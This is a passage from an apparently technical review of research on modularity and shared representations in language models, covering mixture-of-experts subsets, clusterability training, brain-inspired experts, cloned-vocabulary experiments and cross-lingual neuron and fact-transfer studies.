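To test whether parts of EMO work alone, Wang and colleagues ran sample questions from one MMLU domain at a time through the model (453 for physics, for example, and 1,250 for law). In each layer they kept the experts with the highest average routing probability and deleted the others. Averaged over the MMLU domains, EMO's score fell from 42.8% with all 128 experts to 41.4% with 32, 39.9% with 16 and 36.1% with eight. The standard model lost about 10 points with a quarter of its experts and 15 with an eighth. A loss of 15 points would leave it at around 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

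Guessing scores 25%, so the raw point differences understate how much ability EMO loses. With all its experts, EMO scores only 17.8 points above guessing. It keeps 92% of that margin with 32 experts, 84% with 16 and 62% with eight. That is still far better than the standard model, but both models are weak by current standards, and a stronger model would have more ability to lose.

The choice of experts matters, since random subsets soon did no better than guessing. Choosing well doesn't require hundreds of questions, though, because in a separate test a single question preceded by a few worked examples was often enough. A more complex selection method helped the standard model somewhat but didn't prevent its collapse, so poor selection can't be the main cause.

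EMO's subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch on MMLU's catch-all category of miscellaneous subjects. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific domain. We should expect this weakness of real modules, and it suggests that a subset works because it contains what one domain needs, not because any 32 well-trained experts would do.

EMO also changes what the experts respond to. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and clustered the tokens by their routing probabilities. The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health, news reporting and US politics. Tokens from one EMO document had to end up close together, because they shared a pool in training. But the model learned to group separate documents by topic, since the constraint doesn't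 require two articles about health to share a pool.

These experiments show that a subset of experts, together with the intact attention layers, is nearly sufficient for its domain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could disable the experts for gambling or for dangerous biology. This would work only if removing the subset ruined performance in its own domain without harming the others, but an expert that ranks high for biology may also be important for medicine.

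Another approach is to choose the domains in advance and train an expert for each. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports on a model with five such experts. Using four of them gave nearly the full model's performance, but using fewer caused large losses in mathematics and code. Part of what the experts learned also had to go into components they all share. The expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back stayed fixed, and 46.4 when those layers could change too.

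### Training for separate weights

EMO leaves the wiring inside the network alone and controls which blocks a token reaches. Golechha and colleagues act on the weights directly. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and measure clusterability, the share of the squared weight that connects an input to an output in the same cluster:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

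Four equal clusters of inputs and four of outputs divide the matrix into 16 blocks of equal size, and four of these blocks connect matching clusters. If the weights are random, $C$ is about 4/16, or 0.25. If every weight outside the four blocks is half as large as those inside, its square is a quarter as large, and

$$C=\frac{4}{4+12\times 0.25}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57$$

A value of 1 means that the clusters exchange nothing through this matrix.

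The idea that training could encourage such clusters is older. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks are often more clusterable than networks with random weights, and that simple networks can become more so with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues add clusterability to the training objective:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda\sum_u C_u$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $C_u$ is the clusterability of matrix $u$, and $\lambda$, which they set to 40, controls how much clusterability counts. They divide the neurons into consecutive clusters of equal size. This arbitrary grouping loses nothing if it is made before training, when the neurons are interchangeable.

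A one-layer Transformer trained this way solved modular addition (sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock) with almost no weight between clusters. In an image classifier, clusters specialized in particular classes. One was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. The full network still had over 95% accuracy on every class.

Clustering also made the circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues found a circuit for each of the ten classes by deleting connections until only those that contributed to recognizing that class remained. The circuits in the ordinary classifier had 33% to 90% more parameters than those in the clustered one, with an average of 61% more. I suspect much of this difference comes from the penalty itself. With four clusters and a clusterability near 1, about three-quarters of the weights in a layer are close to zero, so fewer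 connections could belong to any circuit. A classifier with as many weights removed, but without clusters, would be a better comparison than an ordinary one.

The evidence from language models is weaker still. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with the clusterability term applied to its feed-forward layers. They then switched on one of the four clusters at a time and recorded whether the model still gave the right answer. No single cluster was enough to give the right answer for about 30% of samples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the clustered model. For most samples in the clustered model, only one or two of the clusters failed when switched on alone.

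They interpret this as most samples needing just one or two clusters. But if only one cluster fails on its own, the other three each succeed on their own, and clusters that can all do the same job aren't specialized. They may be redundant, or the attention layers may predict those tokens with little help from the feed-forward neurons. So the penalty separated the weights, as intended, but didn't clearly give the clusters different functions. Béna and Goodman saw the same gap between structure and function in their two-part network.

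### Experts seeded with four kinds of thinking

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) chose each component's function themselves. Their MiCRo models start from a pre-trained language model and have four experts in every layer, each matched to a brain network. The Language expert corresponds to the language network, the Logic expert to the multiple demand network, and the Social expert to the theory of mind network. The World expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people recall events or imagine future ones.

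AlKhamissi and colleagues train the model in three stages. First, they train only the experts, using a small set of examples prepared to give each expert its intended role. Next, they freeze everything except the router, which learns from the same examples where to send each token. Finally, they train the whole model on a large collection of instructions and answers, which can preserve or change the experts' initial roles.

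The experts largely kept their roles in the finished models, where social questions go mainly to the Social expert and arithmetic to the Logic expert. Removing the Logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the Social expert slightly improved scores on both. On broader exams, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the Language expert, by contrast, receives most tokens in the early layers, whatever the topic, and that removing it hurts performance everywhere. It seems to do general early processing, so it can't be separated from reasoning as Han and colleagues' language neurons could. The difference may be due to size, since Han and colleagues removed only the top 0.1% of neurons for grammar tasks, while MiCRo's Language expert is a large part of every layer.

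The brain-imaging localizers gave a partly independent check on the experts' specialization. The language localizer selected units mostly in the Language expert, and the multiple demand localizer selected units in the Logic expert. But in an early version of the work, the theory of mind localizer did not identify the Social expert, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attributed to the small number of stories in the test. That localizer had also been unreliable in ordinary models, so its failure is only weak evidence against the Social expert.

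MiCRo matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests, including a modular model without the four assigned roles. Some of the reported scores on the broader exams are biased upward because each is the best result from removing either no expert or one. With four experts, that means choosing the best of five scores, which will usually beat a single score even if the experts haven't specialized. The modular baseline's scores were chosen the same way, so comparing MiCRo with that baseline is fairer than comparing it with a model that has no experts to remove.

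MiCRo and EMO differ most in where their categories come from. The people who prepared MiCRo's seed examples decided what counts as logic and what counts as social reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the finished experts match those labels. EMO's groups formed during training without such labels, and they match topics. A document about health contains grammar, arithmetic and other people's feelings, and the pool pushes all of its tokens toward the same experts. Document boundaries therefore couldn't have led EMO to separate logic from language as MiCRo does. They can produce a module for health, but one for arithmetic only to the extent that there are documents devoted to arithmetic.

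### What ordinary training does without the constraint

A constraint rules out some of the solutions that training could otherwise reach. If the constrained model performs almost as well as an unconstrained one, then a modular solution exists with only slightly worse performance. Ordinary training may still not find it, because many different settings of the weights can have nearly the same loss, and nothing in ordinary training favors the modular ones. For example, EMO's standard counterpart had the same architecture and training data, but it did not become modular at the level of experts.

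Zhou and colleagues found domain-specific neurons in all six of the standard models they tested, so the collapse of that model's subsets doesn't necessarily mean that its domains are thoroughly mixed. The neurons were spread across experts. When they selected the top 12.5% of neurons for a domain, the 10% of experts with the most selected neurons held only 36% to 62% of them. Keeping a few whole experts therefore discards many of the neurons a domain needs and keeps many that it doesn't. When a quarter of the neurons in GLM-4.7-Flash were deleted individually, chosen across all experts, the average score on eleven tests was 2.9 points higher than with a method that deletes whole experts. But they chose the neurons to preserve all domains at once, so the experiment doesn't show that a single domain could run alone.

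To measure how far a standard model is from a modular one, Wang and colleagues also trained a model in the ordinary way on 1 trillion tokens, then applied the document pools only for a final 50 billion, less than 5% of the total. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

| Experts kept | Pools throughout training | Pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
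| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

When restricted to a quarter of its experts, the late-trained model lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for a model trained without pools. A short final phase therefore produced much of the benefit. The experts may already have contained groups suited to each domain, so that mainly the router had to change, or the experts may have relearned their roles, since 50 billion tokens is ample training for that. Repeating the final phase with the experts frozen and training only the router would help distinguish these explanations.

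In MiCRo's last stage, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained all the weights on general instructions and no longer enforced the experts' roles, but the experts mostly kept them. Training can therefore preserve a division that it might not have found. However, this stage was short compared with pre-training, and the router was already sending each expert the kind of token it handled best, which put little pressure on the experts to change.

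## Identical text in separate vocabularies: a controlled test of merging

EMO showed that ordinary training can miss a modular solution that performs almost as well as the one it finds. It can also miss a shared one. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained language models on several copies of English that differed only in their token IDs. A model that treated the copies as one language would have little more to learn than a model trained on a single copy. Most of their models instead learned much of English several times over. Howe and Wingate use the term compartmentalization for when a model learns different presentations of the same content separately.

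### One sentence in three vocabularies

A language model receives token numbers, not letters. Each number selects an embedding, the token's starting vector in the residual stream. Howe and Wingate took a vocabulary of $V = 16{,}384$ tokens and repeated it $c$ times, so token $t$ in copy $j$ has the number $jV + t$, where $j$ runs from 0 to $c-1$.

Suppose the vocabulary had only ten tokens, and "cats" was number 2, "chase" 5 and "mice" 7. In three copies, "cats chase mice" would look like this:

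| Copy | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 7 |
| 1 | 12, 15, 17 |
| 2 | 22, 25, 27 |

Each passage uses only one copy, and every copy supplies an equal share of the training text. The embeddings of tokens 12 and 2 start at unrelated random values, as do the output weights that score them as possible next tokens. The model can link the two only through matching statistics, such as 15 following 12 as often as 5 follows 2. Two natural languages usually provide more clues, such as shared names, digits and punctuation, but their grammar and meanings never match this exactly.

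*Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) describes an earlier example of this construction, a "Fake-English" made by adding 2,048 to every token number, and tests it on a small version of BERT.

### What the extra copies cost

Howe and Wingate trained models with about 1 million to 1 billion parameters for a million steps each, on 131 billion tokens of web text. They measured how much the copies hurt training in two ways. The first, slowdown, is the number of steps a model with $c$ copies needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number a single-copy model needs. With eight copies, the 41.9-million-parameter model took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5. The second is the final loss, averaged over the copies. It rose with the number of copies across the six model sizes.

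In the 14.7-million-parameter model, the final loss was 3.932 with one copy, 0.154 higher with two and 0.310 higher with four. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a rise of 0.154 means that $p$ was typically 14% lower. The 1-billion-parameter model is nearly 70 times as large but was no better at merging, since its loss rose by about as much, roughly 0.15 with two copies and 0.35 to 0.44 with eight.

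The models with more copies weren't short of parameters overall either, because each copy adds its own embeddings and output weights. The model that has 14.7 million parameters with one copy has 73.4 million with eight. But the attention and feed-forward layers, where the copies could share computation, have 6.3 million parameters in both cases.

Each of the eight copies gets an eighth of the text, so the slowdown would be eightfold if the amount of text were the only limit and nothing was shared. The actual slowdown is fivefold, which could reflect partial sharing, but another experiment suggests a different explanation. Howe and Wingate trained two-copy models in which the second vocabulary held English, Russian or random tokens. The model fell behind the single-copy model on English when the second vocabulary held either language, but kept up when it held random tokens, even though these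 have nothing to share with English.

If the random tokens took up half of the training data, as a second copy did elsewhere, then half as much English per step was enough. The batches were large, at 131,072 tokens per step, so the amount of text in each was probably not the main limit. The harm from a second copy seems to come mostly from competition for the model's weights. Random tokens barely compete because they have so little structure to learn.

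### Two ways to reach a shared solution

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that a model of this size can handle several copies with shared weights. First, they gave corresponding tokens identical starting embeddings, which training could then change independently. With this change, the 14.7-million-parameter model learned as quickly with two or eight copies as with one, and ended at the same loss. Three smaller models gave the same result with two copies.

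Second, they took a finished single-copy model, duplicated the input and output weights of every token, and trained it for another 20,000 steps, or 2% of the original training. The loss jumped at first, as we would expect. If every token has the same score in all $c$ copies, the model splits its probability evenly among them, and

$$-\ln\frac{p}{c} = -\ln p + \ln c$$

With eight copies, the jump should be about $\ln 8$, or 2.08. To recover, the model only has to learn which copy the passage uses. The loss returned to its earlier level within about 2,000 steps, whether there were two, four or eight copies.

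The two experiments show that a shared solution exists and that training can keep its advantage. Neither shows merging, because the copies shared their representations from the first step. The difficulty is reaching that solution from unrelated starting values.

### Translation without merging

An obvious remedy is to show the model that the copies correspond. Howe and Wingate replaced part of the training text with translation pairs, which give the same passage in two randomly chosen copies, one after the other. They also added a learned vector to each embedding to identify the current copy, so that the second half of a pair was completely predictable from the first.

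The models learned to translate quickly, whatever the number of copies. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, the loss on the second half fell below 0.04 within about 60,000 steps and ended near 0.002, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.8% for the correct token. But the pairs usually made the model slightly worse on ordinary text. They helped only when there were eight copies and the pairs made up a large part of the training data.

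The 1-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. With eight copies, its loss was 0.35 to 0.44 above the single-copy level when pairs made up at most a quarter of the data, and 0.19 to 0.24 above it when they made up half or more. With two copies, more pairs only increased the gap, from 0.15 to 0.24.

Some harm is unsurprising, because once a model can translate, it learns nothing new about English from the second half of a pair. If three-quarters of the training sequences are pairs, more than a third of all tokens are such repeats. The contexts were only 64 tokens long, so each half of a pair also had to fit into about 32 tokens.

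A model could solve the translation task without merging anything. An attention head could look back a fixed distance to the matching token, and a kind of lookup table in the weights could convert 2 into 12. Predicting the next word of an ordinary passage wouldn't use that table. Howe and Wingate didn't test whether their models worked this way, but such a shortcut would explain how a model can translate almost perfectly while learning the two vocabularies separately.

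Parallel text has also had disappointing effects with natural languages. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* that translated sentences had a minimal effect on how well representations matched across languages. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports that placing each document beside its translation did not by itself consistently improve general language understanding.

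### How weight decay moves the threshold

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps restoring it. Changing weight decay alone hardly affected the final loss of the 14.7-million-parameter model, which varied by less than 0.03 across five settings from 0 to 0.2 for each number of copies from two to eight.

It had a much larger effect when combined with translation pairs. When pairs made up three-quarters of the data, the six-copy model's loss dropped to about 4.07 at the strongest setting, while the five-copy model stayed at about 4.34 at every setting. The minimum number of copies needed for a benefit fell from eight to six. The best eight-copy run reached 4.035, lower than any two-copy run.

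I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers six and eight. Howe and Wingate ran each of these settings once and stopped after a million steps, so a run that looks stuck might have improved later, and chance could have decided the outcome of runs near the threshold. The eight-copy threshold appeared again in a much larger model, which is better evidence that some kind of abrupt change is real.

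### Training the copies to look alike

Howe and Wingate also tried rewarding similar activations directly. They encoded 32 passages in two copies and averaged each passage's activations in a middle layer. A contrastive objective then rewarded the model for making the two versions of a passage more similar to each other than to the other passages. For passage $i$, the standard form of this objective is

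$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{s(h_i,h'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(h_i,h'_k)/\tau}}$$

$h_i$ is the average activation for passage $i$ in one copy, $h'_k$ is the average for passage $k$ in the other, $s$ measures their similarity, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The table shows how far the 14.7-million-parameter model's final loss was above the single-copy level. The six- and eight-copy figures in the first column were calculated from the reported share of this excess loss that the objective removed.

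| Copies | Ordinary training | With the contrastive objective | Cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | none |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

As with translation pairs, the method worked best with many copies. With two copies, it gave no gain when the comparison used 32 passages, but using 128 lowered the excess loss to 0.126. Using 512 lowered it to 0.088, removing about 43% of the original excess.

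The formula suggests why. Suppose matching passages have a similarity of 0.5 and all others have 0. With 32 passages, the fraction is $e^5/(e^5+31)$, or 83%, so the objective is already nearly satisfied. With 512 passages, it is only about 22%, so training still pushes the two versions closer together. Howe and Wingate didn't repeat the larger comparisons with four or more copies, so it isn't clear how much of the apparent threshold would remain under a stronger objective.

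In these runs, cosine similarity between the copies rose most where the loss fell most, at six and eight copies. In the weight-decay experiment, the six-copy model's loss dropped nearly to the level of the best eight-copy model, but similarity in the middle layer showed no clear trend. Cosine similarity can be low even when the model uses much of the same computation on the copies, if it represents them in different directions.

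Conversely, *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) reports that giving natural languages a better share of the vocabulary made their representations more similar but did not improve transfer between them.

### One large copy and one small one

Howe and Wingate always divided the text evenly. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, had already used the same construction with unequal shares. They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, mostly on 1.2 billion tokens of English books.

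Their main measure, token efficiency, is the number of tokens a single-copy model would need to match the model's performance on a copy, divided by the number the model received in that copy. A value of 1 means the other copies neither helped nor hurt. The table also gives perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Training text | Perplexity, first copy | Perplexity, second copy | Token efficiency, second copy |
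|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, all the text | 21.9 | – | – |
| One copy, half the text | 25.3 | – | – |
| One copy, a tenth of the text | 48.4 | – | – |
| Two copies, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, one with 50%, the rest sharing the other half | 24.6 | 33.4 | 3.56 |

With two equal copies, the model did worse than two separate models each trained on half the text. With a 90/10 split, it did as well on the smaller copy as if it had trained on twice as much text there, and it did no worse on the larger copy. Schäfer and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks in the first copy and tested them in the second. The more uneven the original split, the better the skills carried over.

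The gradient for a passage is the direction in which training would change the weights to predict it better. The gradients for the two versions of the same passage had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 after even training and 0.53 after training on a 90/10 split. With the 90/10 split, learning from one version should therefore often help the model predict the other.

Similarity between activations separated the two models less clearly. In the evenly trained model, corresponding tokens reached a cosine similarity of 0.88 in a middle layer, even though the copies were hurting each other's performance. The 90/10 model reached 0.96. Schäfer and colleagues gave no figure for unrelated tokens in the same layers, so a component common to all activations could account for much of the 0.88.

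### Does the even split explain the difference?

Both studies found no useful sharing between two copies with an even split, and Howe and Wingate didn't try an uneven one. Their two-copy failures may therefore depend on the split. Repeating their experiment with a 90/10 split would test this.

The even split can't be the whole explanation, because Schäfer and colleagues' ten equal copies had a token efficiency of about 1.7. Howe and Wingate's results may be closer to this than they seem. With eight copies and a fivefold slowdown, each copy received 5/8 as much text as the single-copy model needed to reach the same loss, which is a token efficiency of 8/5, or 1.6.

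Neither figure proves that the copies share anything. Howe and Wingate's model learned English just as quickly when half of its input was apparently random, which would give a token efficiency of 2 even though the random half had nothing to share with the English. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, the ten-copy model trained for ten times as many steps as a single-copy model with a tenth of the text, and the extra steps may have helped. Training a model on one-tenth English and nine-tenths random tokens would measure how much the extra steps help.

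Comparing the two ten-copy models avoids this problem because they took the same number of steps. Each small copy had a lower perplexity when one copy dominated (33.4 with about 67 million tokens) than when all were equal (35.7 with 120 million tokens). The dominant copy therefore helped each small copy more than the loss of about 53 million tokens hurt it.

An uneven split can help even when both copies receive the same amount of text over the whole of training. Schäfer and colleagues trained another model with a 90/10 split for the first half and 10/90 for the second. With three times the usual amount of text, this gave perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both copies under a constant even split. Switching completely from one copy to the other ruined performance on the first. The benefit seems to come from having one copy dominate at a time while the other remains present.

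With English and French, an uneven split produced smaller gains, which faded with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues found no clear sign that the uneven split made the two languages' representations more alike.

### Longer contexts and invented facts

Howe and Wingate used unusual settings that could have hindered merging. Their 64-token context holds only a few sentences, which leaves little room for topic or argument. Their learning rate of 0.00002 was a thirtieth of Schäfer and colleagues' highest rate. A low rate may make it harder to leave a poor solution, although a million such steps can still move weights far from where they started.

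In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with more typical settings. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on two copies of English, using 2,048-token contexts, a learning rate at least five times as high, and a weight decay of 0.1. They measured whether a fact learned in one copy was available in the other, rather than overall loss.

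To do this, they invented 2,048 facts, such as what a fictional company sells, and added each to the training text a controlled number of times in each copy. They then modelled accuracy on questions in copy A as

$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy. Their transfer score is $100\,\beta_B/\beta_A$. If a passage in copy B raises accuracy a tenth as much as one in copy A, the score is 10%.

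The scores were −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one. Gaber and colleagues treat both as indistinguishable from zero. Giving both copies the same text, apart from the invented facts, didn't help. The failure therefore doesn't require short contexts or a very low learning rate, though both of these models had only two copies.

In the 360-million-parameter model, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.01, after adjustment for chance. Gaber and colleagues fitted a single linear transformation to most of the tokens, which raised the similarity of the remaining ones to 0.56. The model had learned much the same arrangement of words in both vocabularies without aligning them.

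Several changes to the smaller model did produce sharing.

| Change | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Identical starting embeddings | 78.6% |
| Words from both copies mixed in 60% of documents | 71.8% |
| 20% of each embedding tied to its counterpart | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied to its counterpart | 82.7% |
| The most frequent 0.1% of tokens shared | −1.3% |
| The most frequent 0.5% of tokens shared | 43.1% |
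| The most frequent 2% of tokens shared | 59.9% |

Here too, sharing rises steeply past a certain point, but the model has only two copies throughout. The frequency of the shared tokens also matters. Sharing 8% of the vocabulary gave a score of 66.9% when those tokens made up 69% of the text, but 51.7% when they made up 47%.

With two copies, mixed documents worked where translation pairs had failed. A model can complete a translation pair by converting each token in turn, but in mixed text it has to predict new words from a context that uses both vocabularies. The studies measured different things in different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. The same mixing method brought no substantial benefit for English and Arabic.

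Identical starting embeddings restored Howe and Wingate's models to the single-copy loss but left a gap in Gaber and colleagues' fact test. Both results can be true, since a model could share the grammar and common phrases that dominate the average loss while keeping some rare facts separate. The size of the gap is uncertain because Gaber and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and because the score depends on how they model learning. A straight-line model gave 78.6%, while a curved model that fitted the data better gave 45.1%. They prefer the straight-line estimate because the curved model's parameters can compensate for each other.

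### Separate vocabularies as a yardstick

Howe and Wingate propose using the construction to measure sharing in ordinary data. They train one model on a single language or format, a second on two with a common vocabulary, and a third on the same two with separate vocabularies. If the second model performs like the first, the two languages or formats share a great deal. If it performs like the third, they share little. If it performs worse than the third, they are interfering with each other.

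Howe and Wingate tried this on English and Chinese Wikipedia, with 767 million tokens in each language and models of 87 to 620 million parameters. On English text, the model with a common vocabulary performed much more like the one with separate vocabularies than like the English-only model. The common vocabulary's small advantage also shrank during training. They take this as preliminary evidence that small models learn the two languages mostly separately, at least early on. They make no such claim about the larger models, which had too little training.

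Comparing against a model with separate vocabularies is less informative for English and Chinese than it looks, because the two languages have few tokens in common and separating their vocabularies changes little. Similar performance shows that the common tokens didn't help much, but both models could still have shared representations to the same extent. The results with cloned English support the assumption that separate vocabularies prevent sharing, but only when the split between the two copies is even and nothing else helps the model share representations.

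Their second test used two formats in one language. They invented 15,000 people and wrote each person's details both as a short biography and as questions and answers, with ten phrasings of each detail. They trained models with 35 million parameters and measured how often each model could complete a detail in a biography, averaging over three runs.

| Training data | Details recalled in biographies |
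|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, common vocabulary | 18.8% |

The models trained on both formats could answer nearly all the questions. But even when the two formats shared a vocabulary, the model could produce fewer than one in five of those details in a biography.

Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats compete for the model's limited capacity and that the question format gets more of it because it is less ambiguous. If so, separate vocabularies would protect the biographies from some of this competition. But a second vocabulary also adds many parameters. Twelve layers of this width hold only about 9 million, so most of the model's 35 million must be in the token embeddings. Some of the rise from 18.8% to 51.5% may come from these extra parameters. A common-vocabulary model with the same total parameters would show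 how much.

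## Languages that come to share neurons and facts

A model trained on two copies of English with separate vocabularies can learn much of the language twice, even though the copies match word for word. Natural languages match less exactly, but many share names, numerals and borrowed words. To find out whether languages merge inside a model, some researchers track a multilingual model's neurons through training, while others test whether a model can recall a fact in one language after learning it in another. The neuron studies suggest more merging than the recall tests do.

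### Reading the language from BLOOM's layers

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed three multilingual models through pre-training. Two are from BLOOM, an open family trained on dozens of languages, and have about 560 million and 7 billion parameters. BLOOM has few public checkpoints, so they also trained a 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages and saved it much more often.

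They first tested how easily a simple classifier could identify the input language from a model's activations. For each language, they took 100 sentences, picked a random token from each, and recorded its activation vector at every layer. They trained the classifier on 80 sentences per language and tested it on the other 20.

Early in BLOOM-560M's training, at step 1,000, the classifier did well at every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered to its earlier level near the output, where the model has to choose words in the right language. In the other two models, language also ended up easier to identify in the last layers than in the middle ones.

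The middle layers can't have lost the information entirely, because the later layers have no other source for it. More likely, language came to account for a smaller part of each vector, which makes it harder for a classifier to find from 80 examples. This would leave more room for representations that several languages share, but the experiment doesn't show that any exist.

### Neurons for one concept in several languages

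To look for shared representations, Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 concepts, each a word sense such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, then used a translation model to translate them all into the other languages. They scored each neuron by average precision, as Zhang and colleagues had done for T5, and took the 500 highest-scoring neurons as the concept neurons for that concept in that language.

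By the end of training, two languages shared an average of 83 of their 500 concept neurons. BLOOM-560M has 98,304 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. The scores of all neurons also became more correlated between languages. Most of this change had happened by step 100,000, and the later checkpoints looked almost identical.

Languages with the same script tended to match more closely. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but use different scripts, also matched well, so shared tokens can't fully explain the overlap. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17, which include some of the layers where the language had become hardest to identify.

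Some of the overlap may be unrelated to the concepts. Because the sentences are translations of one another, a neuron that responds to names, numbers or long sentences could score similarly in every language. Comparing the Spanish neurons for "earthquake" with the Chinese neurons for "joy" would show how much overlap arises this way.

Language-specific neurons don't necessarily disappear as shared neurons increase. Leino and Tiedemann found that representations began to match across languages fairly early in training, yet the number of language-specific neurons tended to grow. They therefore doubt that counting these neurons is a good way to measure sharing.

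### Spanish neurons that produce English text

Riemenschneider and Frank then used the concept neurons to steer BLOOM-560M's output. They used Spanish sentences to find the 500 neurons for each concept, and fixed each neuron at its median activation on sentences containing that concept. At each checkpoint, they generated 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts, with no prompt except a special token, and used a program to identify the languages.

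At step 10,000, most of the texts were in Spanish, with a substantial number in English. At step 400,000, most were in English. One text steered by the Spanish "earthquake" neurons began "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday".

The count shows that the late neurons no longer made the model write in Spanish, but it covered only the languages of the texts, not how often they were about the right concept. A late text steered by the Chinese "earthquake" neurons mentions risks to a city and its infrastructure but no earthquake. Counting topics would strengthen the evidence, as would a comparison with the languages the model uses without steering.

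These results suggest that the representations were separate at first and became shared later. At step 10,000, the model could already write about earthquakes, but the neurons found from Spanish text still led mostly to Spanish output. The results don't distinguish fusion from takeover, because Riemenschneider and Frank selected the concept neurons again at each checkpoint. The shared neurons at the end might be the early Spanish ones, the early English ones or new ones. The English output could reflect a takeover by English, or the model could be defaulting to the most common language in BLOOM's training data. Ablating the early Spanish neurons in the late model would help settle the question.

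*Crosscoding Through Time* reports a similar sequence for grammar in BLOOM. After 6 billion tokens, one learned feature detected main verbs in English only, while the features shared between languages mostly detected punctuation. By 55 billion tokens, many more features responded to several languages, including one for the concept "boss". The study describes the early features as merging, but new shared features could also have replaced them. Both studies examined BLOOM, so they can't show how common this sequence is in other models.

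### The same facts in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied facts in a much more controlled setting. They trained small Transformers, most with about 2 million parameters, on facts about where and when invented people were born and died. Their two "languages" are sets of sentence templates made of random tokens, but names, cities and years are the same in both. In one language, "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield" means that she was born in Sheffield. In the other, the same fact is written "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield".

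Some facts are parallel, which means they appear in the training text in every template of both languages. Each remaining fact appears in only one language, and at least one of that language's templates is held back for testing. The in-language test uses the held-back templates, and the cross-language test uses the other language's templates. Blum and colleagues varied the share of parallel facts from 0% to 30% while keeping the total amount of training text the same.

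The models scored over 99% on the in-language test but between 40% and 100% on the cross-language test. To find out what the successful models did differently, Blum and colleagues compared the models' internal responses to pairs of sentences in two ways.

The first measure compares activations. It is the cosine similarity between two sentences' residual-stream vectors, recorded at the token just before the answer and joined across all layers. The second uses gradients, as Schäfer and colleagues did with copied vocabularies, to estimate whether learning one sentence's answer would help the model predict the other's.

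In a model trained with 30% parallel facts, two sentences about people born in Bern were similar whichever languages they were in. With 16%, sentences about Bern resembled one another more than they resembled sentences about Madrid, but those in the same language were the most alike. With 8%, the Bern sentences formed two groups, one for each language.

The difference appeared early, around checkpoint 564 in runs that lasted to checkpoint 40,000 or beyond. The model with 8% parallel facts went through a phase in which it represented sentences in the same language as more alike than sentences with the same meaning. The model with 30% skipped this phase and ended with perfect cross-language recall. Blum and colleagues report the same pattern in dozens of models.

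They summarize the similarities in a language unification score:

$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

$X$ and $Y$ are a fact's representations in the two languages' templates, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is average cosine similarity. If a fact's sentences have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the fact scores 0.67. An untrained model scores about 1 because it doesn't yet process the languages differently, so a high score means little until the model can recall facts.

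The unification score correlated with cross-language accuracy at 0.97 when calculated from activations and 0.94 when calculated from gradients. Part of this correlation arises because more parallel facts raise both the score and the accuracy. A further test used 110 runs that also varied in the balance between the languages and in how many tokens the templates shared. Among these runs, choosing one by its score worked about as well as choosing one with a small cross-language test.

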